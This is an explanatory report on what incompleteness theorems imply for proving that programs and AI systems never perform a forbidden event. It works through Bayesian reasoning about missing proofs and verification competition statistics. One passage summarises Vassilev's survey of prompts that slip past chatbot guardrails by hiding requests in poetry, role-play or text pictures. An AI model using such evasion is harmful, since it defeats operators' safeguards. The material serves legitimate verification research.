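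Pérez-Acle also calculates that if the checker takes $n$ bits to write down, $q$ needs $n$ bits plus a constant. A bigger checker will certify more programs but will still fail to certify a safe one of about its own size. He built and ran a $q$ for each of four sound checkers. None of the checkers certified its $q$, and no $q$ ever acted.

The argument that $q$ is safe depends entirely on the checker being sound. An unsound checker might certify $q$, and $q$ would then find the certificate and open the safe.

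### A program that searches for a contradiction in set theory

Nobody would write $q$ for practical use, and its self-reference can make the result look like a trick. The second incompleteness theorem gives an example without self-reference, a program that lists the theorems of ZFC one by one and opens the safe if it derives a contradiction, such as $0 = 1$. This program is safe exactly when ZFC is consistent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that ZFC cannot prove the program safe, because a proof that the search runs forever would amount to a proof that ZFC is consistent, which the second theorem rules out.

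Such a program can be very small. Researchers measure its size in the states of a Turing machine, which correspond to the rows of its instruction table. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine had 432 states by August 2025, and four improvements between 11 and 21 October 2026 reduced that to 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and formalised it with Claude in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. With two symbols on the tape, it has 430 instructions, which fit into about half a kilobyte.

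The formal check is worth having because the 7,910-state machine relied on a result that the logician Harvey Friedman had announced without publishing a proof. The current machine searches for a proof of $0 = 1$ in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The axiom makes no difference here, because a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield, cited by BusyBeaverWiki, implies that if ZFC can prove that a Turing machine runs forever, ZF can too. Each of these machines halts if its search succeeds, so making it open the safe takes only one more instruction at the end.

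The smallest machine whose halting ZF cannot decide is known to have between 6 and 215 states. The lower bound holds because the Busy Beaver Challenge's proof for five states uses only methods that ZF can formalise. Aaronson once conjectured that 20 states would be enough, and in 2025 he was considering 7, 8 or 9.

Anyone's credence that this program is safe should equal their credence that ZFC is consistent. Most mathematicians put that credence very close to 1, because set theorists have found no contradiction in ZFC in a century of work.

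### Why an unsettled safety claim is true

Both of these programs have unsettled safety claims, and both are safe if the systems they search are consistent. The same holds in general: if a system that contains Q leaves a safety claim unsettled, the claim is true. The proof starts from a program that is unsafe:

1. Suppose $p$ is unsafe. Then it performs the forbidden event at some step $t$.
2. Write down the contents of its memory at every step from 0 to $t$. This record is finite, and each entry follows from the one before by a calculation with particular numbers.
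3. Q can carry out every such calculation, just as it can prove that $2 + 3 = 5$. The record therefore translates into a proof in Q that $p$ performs the forbidden event.
4. Any system $T$ that contains Q contains this proof too, so $T$ refutes $S(p)$.

$T$ therefore refutes the safety claim $S(p)$ of every unsafe program $p$. By definition, $T$ does not refute an unsettled claim, so if $S(p)$ is unsettled, $p$ is safe. The argument also works for programs that take input or use randomness, because the record can include the inputs and the results of the coin tosses.

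For a sound system $T$ that contains Q, this leaves three kinds of program:

| Program | Does $T$ prove $S(p)$? | Does $T$ refute $S(p)$? | Is $S(p)$ unprovable in $T$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with a proof | yes | no | no |
| Safe, with an unsettled claim | no | no | yes |
| Unsafe | no | yes | yes |

The word "unprovable" covers the last two rows. It applies to the safety of the ZFC program, and also to the safety of a program whose only instruction opens the safe, since a sound system proves no false claims. Gödel's theorem is therefore no reason to assume that an unprovable safety claim is true. That conclusion also requires that the system does not refute the claim. Nor does unprovability show that a program is unsafe, because the second row, safe programs whose safety cannot be proved, is never empty.

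The steps differ in how much they assume about $T$. Going from "not refuted" to "safe" requires only that $T$ contain Q. Going from "refuted" to "unsafe" requires more than consistency. Suppose we add to ZFC the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". By the second incompleteness theorem, the resulting theory is still consistent if ZFC is. But it refutes the safety claim of the ZFC program, which is safe. How far we can trust a refutation therefore depends on the system that produced it, whereas anyone can check a recorded run by repeating it.

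### Goldbach's conjecture

Nobody yet knows which row of the table the Goldbach program belongs in. The program, which is even smaller than the ZFC machine, opens the safe if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. A discussion on Lean Zulip (2024), a chat forum for users of Lean, is about a formally verified 27-state Turing machine for this search. Its author, Yijun Leng, then noticed that two of the states were the same, reducing the total to 26.

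Goldbach's conjecture was still open at the start of December 2026, although the Riemann hypothesis had been settled in late November. The most notable recent progress is a proof of a weaker statement, which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found in September, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. The weaker statement is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Primes qualify, with one factor each, but so do $8 = 2 \times 2 \times 2$ and $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$, so $20 = 8 + 12$ is an allowed sum. Alexander Mangerel proved the statement in 2024 for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof removes both restrictions, and Lean has checked it. A program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to the weaker statement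 is therefore provably safe, but the Goldbach program's safety remains unproved.

Any future announcement about Goldbach's conjecture will need a careful reading. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote and proved a Lean statement that resembles the conjecture, and the proof passed six checks by proof-checking software. Subtraction of whole numbers in Lean cannot go below zero, so $6 - 20$ is 0. Karazoupis used a difference of this kind in place of an exact equation, which made the pair 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upward. In a follow-up test of 999,998 even numbers, the pair was wrong for all but one. The checkers made no error, because the statement as written is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

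A reader asked the logician Peter Smith (2009) whether the conjecture could be true but unprovable in ordinary arithmetic. Smith replied that if somebody showed that the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted in arithmetic, "we'd ipso facto have a proof" that it is true, because a counterexample would have made it refutable. Showing this is therefore at least as hard as proving the conjecture. Smith suspected that the conjecture is true and has a proof in Peano arithmetic, but he had little confidence in this.

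Hazen (2004), in *consistency of PA?*, made the same point about formal systems. If ZFC proves that Goldbach's conjecture is consistent with Peano arithmetic, then ZFC proves the conjecture, because ZFC can also prove that Q would refute the conjecture if it were false. Hazen adds that statements of other forms behave differently. ZFC proves that the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent with Peano arithmetic, yet the sentence is false. It asserts that a certain proof exists, and for assertions of existence the asymmetry is reversed. An unsettled one is false, because a true one would have an example that Q could verify.

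The same reasoning applies to an exact claim that an AI system will never do something unsafe. If a researcher showed that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove the claim, anyone who accepts the assumptions behind that result would have to conclude that the system is safe.

Showing that a safety claim is unprovable in ZFC may not tell us whether the claim is true. Suppose a program alternates between searching for a contradiction in ZFC and searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and opens the safe if it finds either. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove this program safe, because such a proof would also establish ZFC's consistency. This holds whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true. But the program is safe only if the conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is.

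Every proof that a sentence is unprovable in a system also depends on an assumption from outside that system. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that ZFC fails to prove some sentence would also show that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove. A commenter on Aaronson's post concludes that such proofs always use a stronger theory, such as ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is consistent.

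### Requirements that no finite record can settle

The asymmetry depends on the word "never". If a program breaks the rule about the safe, it does so at a particular step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. Other reasonable requirements on an AI system lack this feature, such as response, which requires that every request eventually gets an answer. A customer who has waited a million steps may get an answer at the next one, so no finite record can show that the program has failed. Nor can one show that it has succeeded, since there is always another request to come.

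The search for a contradiction in ZFC shows what goes wrong. Consider two customer-service programs, both adapted from Pérez-Acle's proofs:

- The silent clerk ignores the content of each request, searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and answers only if it finds one.
- The cautious clerk numbers the possible requests. On request $n$ it checks the first $n$ texts for a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, answers if there is none, and otherwise hangs forever.

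If ZFC is consistent, the silent clerk never answers anybody and the cautious clerk answers everybody. ZFC cannot prove either fact, because each is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC. If ZFC is also sound, it cannot disprove either fact. ZFC therefore leaves the claim "every request eventually gets an answer" unsettled for both programs, though the claim is false for the silent clerk and true for the cautious one. So we cannot infer whether a response claim like this is true from the fact that it is unsettled.

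Confidentiality fails in the same way. Pérez-Acle models it with a program that receives one secret bit and must publish the same series of values whichever value the bit has. An observer sees the values but not their timing, and cannot tell a run that has stopped from one that is still working. One such program publishes a 0 at once if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, it publishes a 0 only after finding a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, one series contains a value and the other is empty, so the program leaks the secret. ZFC cannot prove this because it cannot rule out that the program will eventually publish the missing 0. A definition of confidentiality that took timing into account might give a different result, and Pérez-Acle limits the claim to this model.

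He calls a category of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every program in it and never confirms one outside it. The table lists his results, and the last column adds what an unsettled claim of compliance would mean in a sound system.

| Requirement | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? | If the claim is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: never open the safe | yes | no | it is true |
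| Confidentiality: publish the same values whatever the secret is | no | no | it may be true or false |
| Response: eventually answer every request | no | no | it may be true or false |
| Any requirement on visible behaviour that some programs meet and others break | not if a silent program breaks it | not if a silent program meets it | it depends on the requirement |
| Any of the three, judged only on a fixed number of steps and requests | yes | yes | this cannot happen |

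The fourth row concerns a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. Every requirement counts this program as either compliant or in violation. We cannot confirm that a program belongs to whichever category includes the silent one, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act. A silent program meets the safety requirement but violates the response requirement.

Adding a deadline to a requirement can restore the asymmetry. "Every request gets an answer within a million steps" is a "never" claim, because it means that no request ever goes a million steps without an answer. Any violation shows up a million steps after the request, so a claim of this kind that can be neither proved nor disproved is true. Engineers who want to be able to catch violations of a requirement therefore have a reason to include a time limit.

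An observer must also be able to recognise the forbidden event when it happens. The rule "never send a message that will eventually lead somebody to do harm" does not meet this condition, because a record that ends when the program sends the message cannot show that the program has broken the rule. To apply the asymmetry to an AI system, one would first have to replace such a rule with one about events that a finite record can settle.

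### Incompleteness papers about AI

Several recent papers apply incompleteness to AI, and they use "safe" in different ways. Gumbau Mezquita's usage is closest to the one here. He argues that any framework able to describe a general-purpose AI must include Peano arithmetic and is therefore incomplete, so a verifier working inside it will either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates. This is correct for verifiers that must judge every system, but it doesn't show that a verifier would miss any particular AI, because an incomplete framework can still prove many safety claims. His alignment properties also include every non-trivial property of the function a program computes, such as whether the program always gives an answer. A claim about one of these properties that the framework leaves unsettled may be false.

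Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. In this report's terms, that is the soundness of a checker, not the safety of a program. They define a system as trusted if people assume it is safe, and as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

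The proof uses a construction similar to $q$. In the simplest case, an AI system $A$ judges whether programs always terminate, and $A$ itself always finishes. A program $P$ runs $A$ on $P$'s own text, loops forever if $A$ outputs that $P$ terminates, and otherwise stops. If $A$ makes no false claims, it cannot output that $P$ terminates, because $P$ would then loop forever. Therefore $P$ terminates. A person who trusts $A$ can conclude this from the argument, but $A$ will never output it.

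The person does better than $A$ here only because of the extra premise that $A$ is sound. For this reason, Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's older argument that Gödel's theorem shows human minds surpass any machine. Their theorem implies that if people trust an AGI, in this strict sense, their trust is misplaced, because the system makes a false claim about something. Making a false claim is very different from performing a forbidden event. A sound system that gives no verdict on one awkward program has done nothing wrong, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that practical deployments may rely on looser definitions. The asymmetry does not carry over to their notion of safety either. If $A$ falsely claims that a program always terminates, there may be no finite run that reveals the error.

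Two other papers use a version of incompleteness that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million. Chaitin showed that for each sound system $T$, once $n$ is above some threshold, $T$ proves no statement of the form "$K(x) > n$", although infinitely many such statements are true. The proof uses a program that searches the proofs in $T$ for one that establishes $K(x) > n$ for some $x$, and then prints that $x$. The program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$, so for large $n$ it is much shorter than $n$ bits. If the search succeeded, this short program would print a string that $T$ had proved no program of $n$ bits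 or fewer can print. Because $T$ is sound, that cannot happen, so $T$ contains no such proof.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies this to the guardrails meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful prompts. He calls a system secure if it blocks every prompt its operator's policy forbids. With an exact policy this would be a "never" claim about the guardrail, so his definition is close to the one used here. He concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". But the unprovable truth in his proof is that a forbidden prompt $x$ has complexity above $n$, and a guardrail can block a prompt without determining its complexity. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". If a forbidden prompt also contains a million random letters, no proof of its complexity exists, but a simple word filter will still block it.

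The theorem therefore does not establish the conclusion. Vassilev's survey of actual attacks is much better evidence that existing guardrails fail. It covers prompts that hide a request in poetry, role-play or pictures made of text characters, and cites near-perfect success rates for attacks on AI agents. Those guardrails fail because language is ambiguous and an exact policy is hard to write. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and updating the policy, makes sense even without the theorem.

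*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's paper and defines a single interaction as safe if the system's output on one input complies with a policy. This is narrower than a safety claim, which covers everything a program will ever do. Hasan proves that, for $n$ above some threshold, no sound system can prove that an interaction $x$ both complies with the policy and has $K(x) > n$. He infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier has to prove only that an interaction complies, and the unprovable part of Hasan's statement is that $K(x) > n$.

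A policy might require a self-driving car's planned stopping distance to be shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. Checking compliance means comparing two numbers, even if the sensor data include millions of bits of random noise that make the complexity of the interaction enormous. Whenever a program can check in finite time that an output complies with a policy, the record of the check translates into a proof of compliance in Q. Hasan's own recommendation that each output come with a proof of compliance presupposes that compliant outputs have such proofs.

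Chaitin's theorem applies directly to safety claims because "$K(x) > n$" is a "never" claim, namely that no program of at most $n$ bits ever prints $x$. Let $n$ be above the threshold for ZFC, and let $x$ be the record of $n + 31$ tosses of a fair coin. Now suppose a program runs all programs of at most $n$ bits side by side and opens the safe if any of them prints exactly $x$ and stops. ZFC cannot prove this program safe, whatever the tosses were. But there are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of at most $n$ bits, each prints at most one such string, and $x$ was equally likely to be any of $2^{n+31}$ strings. The probability that the program is unsafe is therefore below $2^{-30}$, which is less than one in a billion.

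## When a missing proof is evidence of danger

A missing proof is evidence of danger when people can usually find a proof for safe systems of the same kind. Suppose nearly every supplier of railway signalling software can prove that its program never shows two trains a green light for the same stretch of track, and one supplier has tried for a year without success. An inspector would have good reason to suspect a fault in that supplier's program. The coin-toss program's missing proof is no reason to worry, because the program is almost certainly safe even though ZFC cannot prove it.

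### Bayes' rule for a missing proof

Bayes' rule gives the credence that a person should hold after learning some evidence. Here it needs two numbers. The prior, $u$, is the credence that the system is unsafe before anyone looks for a proof. The proof rate, $s$, is the share of safe systems of the same kind for which the search would find a proof. If the checker is sound, the search always fails for an unsafe system, and it fails with probability $1-s$ for a safe one. Bayes' rule then gives

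$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{no proof found}) = \frac{u}{u + (1-u)(1-s)}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, the prior is 10%. With a proof rate of 90%, the search finds proofs for 810 of the 900 safe systems, leaving 90 safe systems unproved along with the 100 unsafe ones. The chance that an unproved system is unsafe is then 100 in 190, or about 53%. With a proof rate of 30%, 630 safe systems remain unproved and the chance is 100 in 730, or about 14%. With a proof rate of zero, all 1,000 systems remain unproved and the chance is still 10%.

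A missing safety proof can be evidence that a system is unsafe, but only if people can sometimes find proofs for safe systems of that kind. If a theorem showed that no safe system of some kind has such a proof, the lack of one could not help anyone tell safe systems from unsafe ones. So anyone who argues that nobody can ever prove an advanced AI safe cannot also treat a missing proof as a sign that a particular advanced AI is unsafe.

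Such a theorem would still be bad news because, although it would not make the systems any worse on average, it would take away one way of picking out the good ones. With a proof rate of 90%, an operator could choose to run only the 810 proved systems, none of which would ever perform the forbidden event. If the proof rate were zero, the operator could not sort the systems this way, and each one would carry the same 10% risk.

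Rice's and Gödel's theorems do not determine how often a proof can be found for a particular kind of program. The rate could be 99% for signalling software and close to zero for language models.

The proof rate also depends on who has looked for a proof and how hard. If nobody has tried to find one, or if nobody has stated the safety claim formally, the rate is zero and the missing proof is not evidence either way. An outsider often knows only that no proof has been published. The relevant rate is then the share of safe systems whose developers would have found a proof and published it.

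### Failed searches for a violation

A search that finds no violations is evidence that a system is safe, and can be strong evidence, but it does not establish safety. The exposure rate, $r$, is the share of unsafe systems of that kind that the search would expose. Suppose that no safe system can be proved safe and that the exposure rate is 90%. Among the same 1,000 systems, the search exposes 90 of the 100 unsafe ones, leaving 10 unsafe systems and 900 safe ones. The credence that a remaining system is unsafe therefore falls from 10% to 10 in 910, or about 1%, even though the safe systems are no easier to prove safe than before.

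Often both searches fail, and then the two rates work against each other. The result is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe:

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{1-r}{1-s}.$$

If both rates are 90%, the second fraction is 1 and the credence stays at 10%. The credence rises if the proof rate is higher than the exposure rate, and falls if the proof rate is lower. So we need some idea of both rates to judge whether an unresolved case is evidence for or against safety.

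The exposure rate has to be the rate for violations that might exist in the program being tested. A test on the first million even numbers would expose many badly written programs, but it would reveal nothing new about the Goldbach program, because mathematicians have already checked the conjecture far beyond that range.

### The Riemann hypothesis before and after its proof

The divisor program, which opens the safe only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, was safe but uncertified from about 2000 until November 2026.

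For most of that time, the missing proof was a very weak reason to suspect the program. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of them. That suggests a proof rate of perhaps one in seven over 25 years, although seven problems chosen for their difficulty make a poor sample. At that rate, someone who began with a 5% credence that the program was unsafe should have raised it to about 6%.

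The proof rate then changed quickly. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the next day, notes that the company had written out its results in full in Lean. Suppose a mathematician had then judged that the new AI systems would prove half of all true conjectures of this difficulty within a year. A further year without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have raised a 5% credence that it is false to about 9.5%, if the systems had no comparable chance of finding a counterexample. The proof arrived ten weeks later, and the credence fell to nearly zero.

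A machine prover can fail to prove a claim only if somebody has stated that claim in the prover's language. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how this was done for the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll first had to formalise the theory of the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros the hypothesis is about.

### What "unknown" turns out to mean in verification competitions

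Competitions between verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute claims about other programs, give real values for both rates. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) pairs each network with a property and a time limit. A typical property is that no small change to a given image alters the network's classification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A verifier gets 10 points for either proving that a property holds or finding a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. It gets nothing if it runs out of time, crashes or returns "unknown".

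SV-COMP, the main competition for ordinary software, works similarly. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists 2 points for a correct proof, 1 for a correctly reported violation, and penalties of 32 for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm. "Unknown" again scores zero, and *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) defines it as a failure to compute a result. A verifier does better to return "unknown" than to guess because the penalties are so heavy.

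At VNN-COMP 2026 the winning verifier, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases on the main track. It proved that 1,982 properties hold and found violations of 1,182. On several benchmarks at least one verifier settled every case, so we can look up how the cases that another verifier left open came out:

| Benchmark | Properties that hold / fail | Verifier | Proved | Violations found | Left open | Open cases that fail |
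|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 139 / 47 | NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 3 | 3 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 139 / 47 | CORA | 137 | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Text filters for chatbots (safeNLP) | 418 / 662 | Bright | 278 | 659 | 143 | 3 |
| Stability of a drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 68 / 12 | PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 72 | 4 |

NeuralSAT proved every true property of the aircraft networks, so each case it left open had to be a violation. CORA found every violation in the same networks, and both of its open cases were true. These numbers are very small, but the chatbot filters give a larger sample, in which 61% of all properties fail but only 2% of those Bright left open do. On the drone controller, PyRAT proved nothing, as in the worked example with a proof rate of zero, so its missing proofs are not evidence either way. Its failure to find a violation is some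 evidence that a property is true, because 15% of all the properties fail but only 6% of those it left open do.

A case that one verifier leaves open may be solved by another. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* (neural network verification) found that in the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN, two verifiers with competitive results on one group of networks, each solved many cases that the other left unsolved. Failure by several verifiers with different methods is therefore stronger evidence of danger than failure by one. But multiplying their failure rates together would overstate that evidence, because the same cases tend to be hard for all of them.

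Some cases stay open for years and then become easy. When researchers first tried to verify the aircraft networks, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds each.

Others are still open. The proposer of a new benchmark first ran $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN on 60,000 properties of image classifiers trained to be robust, and 2,994 of the runs timed out after 1,000 seconds. The benchmark uses 60 of these properties, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved 27 and refuted 11, leaving 22 open. Two other verifiers also found 11 violations each. If these were the same 11, most of the violations may already have been found, and most of the remaining properties may be true.

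That inference would fail if the verifiers all search in similar ways and miss the same violations. One of the competition's benchmarks, SoundnessBench, tests for this problem. It contains planted violations that the standard search methods have trouble finding.

SV-COMP allows the same comparison on a much larger scale, because each of its tasks comes with the correct answer. The latest edition had 36,402 tasks for C programs (SV-COMP, 2026). The required property holds in 24,567 of them and fails in the other 11,835, or 32.5%. Many of the tasks ask whether a program can ever call a particular function, which is just like asking whether it can open the safe. About 2,400 ask whether a program always terminates, which is not a "never" claim.

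The next table combines these totals with the results that Beyer and Strejček report for the three best verifiers. The correct answers include those that no second tool confirmed.

| Verifier | Proof rate | Exposure rate | Unsafe share of programs without a proof | Unsafe share of programs left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 48% | 46% | 48% | 33.5% |
| CPAchecker | 59% | 69% | 54% | 26.8% |
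| Symbiotic | 37% | 63% | 43% | 22.1% |

Someone who learns only that UAutomizer has not proved a program safe should raise their credence that the program is unsafe from 32.5% to 48%. If they also learn that UAutomizer has not found a violation, their credence should drop back to 33.5%. When Symbiotic finds neither a proof nor a violation, that is moderate evidence that the program is safe, because Symbiotic is much better at finding violations than at proving their absence.

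These percentages depend heavily on the mix of programs. The Hardness category contains 6,789 programs, all safe, and UAutomizer proved only a few hundred of them. Without that category, 40% of the remaining programs are unsafe, as are about half of those for which UAutomizer answered "unknown". An "unknown" then makes it more likely that a program is unsafe, whereas with Hardness included it is neutral. Applying the figures to a new system therefore requires knowing which of the test programs it resembles. The benchmark also leaves out every program whose correct answer is unknown, which probably makes safe software look easier to prove safe than it is.

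A verdict of "safe" is good evidence but not infallible. UAutomizer gave three wrong proofs, against more than 11,000 correct ones.

### Whether stronger provers make a missing proof more informative

AI systems have become far better at finding proofs, which makes a missing proof more worrying. Suppose the prior probability that a system is dangerous is 10%. If the chance of finding a proof for a safe system rises from 30% to 90%, the probability of danger after a failed search rises from 14% to 53%. At 99%, it would be 92%. Lean's own list of milestones has a January 2026 entry for an AI prover that had solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition for university students. By November, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Reports of a failed search should therefore give its date, because a failure in January is weak evidence of what the provers of November would have found.

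These are results in mathematics, where somebody has already stated the claim precisely. Proof rates for real software vary widely. In the software verification competition SV-COMP, the score of one verifier, Mopsa, implies that it proved roughly 80% of the 2,122 safe tasks in a set of 2,318 from Linux device drivers. If a similar driver had a 10% prior probability of a violation, Mopsa's failure to prove it safe would raise that probability to about a third. Another set has 836 tasks from Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from the computer that hosts them. Mopsa scored zero there, and the best score by any verifier was 71 points out of a possible 1,014. For this code, a missing proof from Mopsa is no evidence of a violation, and one from any other verifier is very weak evidence.

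AI could raise such rates by building verifiers as well as by searching for individual proofs. Vibecheck, a verifier whose code an AI model wrote at a person's direction, took second place at VNN-COMP 2026. It settled 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers, which suggests that AI can already build competitive verifiers.

Proving properties of real software also takes work that a stronger prover does not remove. Lean's website describes how Amazon Web Services verifies Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of it. They then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers only the model, and only testing connects the model to the code customers use. If a company has no such proof, the most likely explanation may be that nobody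 has built the model.

Better AI should also find more violations, which would make a missing proof less alarming. If the proof rate and the exposure rate both rise to 99%, an open case doesn't change the credence, though only one system in a hundred would still be open. Missing proofs will become more alarming only where provers improve faster than searches for violations, or where people look for proofs but not for violations. Neither theorem provers nor SV-COMP's results show whether proving or finding violations will improve faster for AI systems.

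For large AI models, the proof rate is close to zero. The largest network Ladner and colleagues give details for has 138 million parameters, and the properties concern small changes to the pixels of an image. The competition also includes two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but their designers kept them to two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify. Leading language models are vastly larger, and nobody has written a formal safety claim for most of what people want from them. The lack of a safety proof for such a model should therefore barely change anyone's credence that it is unsafe.

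## How likely an unproved safety claim is to be false

The examples of Bayes' rule assumed a 10% prior. One way to get a real figure is to calculate what share of a population of programs is unsafe. That share depends on which programs the population contains and how often each one occurs. It differs from a credence about a single program, which depends on what somebody knows about that program.

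If someone knows only that a program was drawn at random from a population, their credence that it is unsafe should equal the share of unsafe programs in that population. People usually know more than that. For example, the Goldbach program is short, but the share of short programs that are unsafe is a poor guide to whether it is unsafe. Large even numbers tend to be sums of two primes in very many ways, and mathematicians have checked the smaller ones, so a counterexample would be very surprising.

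### Random programs

Pérez-Acle measured the share for one population in simulations he published in November 2026. He generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a total of 2.2 million. They ran on a simple machine that stores a few whole numbers. An instruction could change or compare these numbers, jump to another line, publish a value, open the safe or stop. Pérez-Acle labelled a program only when he could establish whether it was safe, for example because it stopped, returned to an earlier configuration or contained no instruction to open the safe. Outlasting a time limit was not enough for a program to count as safe. He left the unresolved programs out of the error counts.

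Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and the figure stayed between 1.4% and 1.9% at every length. At each length, at least half of the unsafe programs had opened the safe by step 6, and the slowest in the whole sample took 123 steps. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 or more steps missed none.

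For this population, then, a short test is very informative. If none of 2.2 million programs first opens the safe after step 123, the share that do so is below about one in 700,000, with 95% confidence. Someone who draws a new program in the same way and watches it for 128 steps without seeing the safe open can lower their credence that it is unsafe from 1.6% to below about one in 700,000, without proving anything. However, the sample cannot rule out programs that open the safe only after an enormous number of steps, because these would probably be among the unresolved ones.

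Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical": programs that defeat a test exist for every test length, but they seldom arise by chance. He also warns that the simulations do not estimate how deployed AI agents behave, since a different way of drawing programs would give different rates. For example, one of his control programs searches for a square of at least one million and opens the safe when it finds one, at step 1,001. A person can write that program in a minute, and it passes the 128-step test that caught every unsafe program in the random sample.

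Longer tests do not help with every requirement. In the same simulations, between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept their secret failed the confidentiality test, and this share did not shrink as the test got longer. These programs publish the same endless series of values whatever the secret is, but at different speeds, so one series is longer than the other whenever the test stops.

### How the language changes the share

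About a third of the three-state models that Pérez-Acle classified are unsafe, twenty times the share among his random programs. Theorems about the halting problem show how large such differences can be. They apply here if we treat halting as opening the safe.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that one fast algorithm settles the halting problem for nearly all Turing machines of a common kind. These machines have a tape with a left end, where the head starts, and they break down if the head moves off that end. "Nearly all" means that the share of $n$-state machines that the algorithm settles approaches 100% as $n$ grows.

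The proof uses a random walk. A random machine with a huge number $n$ of states will usually enter a new state at each of its first $k$ steps. The instruction for each new state is random and independent of the earlier ones, so the head is equally likely to go left or right. Such a walk, starting at the edge of the tape, eventually steps off it with probability 1. If we choose $k$ large enough, and then $n$ much larger, almost every machine falls off the tape before it halts or repeats a state. The algorithm runs each machine for $n$ steps and checks whether this happens.

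The share of machines that halt approaches zero if the head falling off the tape does not count as halting. If it does count, the share of the same machines that halt approaches 100%. Hamkins and Miasnikov call it unsatisfactory that their result depends on the model of computation. Their proof fails for a tape that is endless in both directions, because the head cannot fall off. For such tapes, they could show only that an algorithm can decide whether a machine halts for about 13.5% of machines, or $1/e^2$, because that is the share with no instruction to halt.

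Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, still listed the two-way case as open. Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, then proved that a small restriction reverses the result. He considered only machines whose early instructions do not mention high-numbered states. Such machines can still compute every computable function, but no algorithm settles halting for nearly all of them, whichever kind of tape they use. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, showed that even without the restriction, no algorithm can settle halting on a set of programs for which the proportion of exceptions shrinks exponentially fast.

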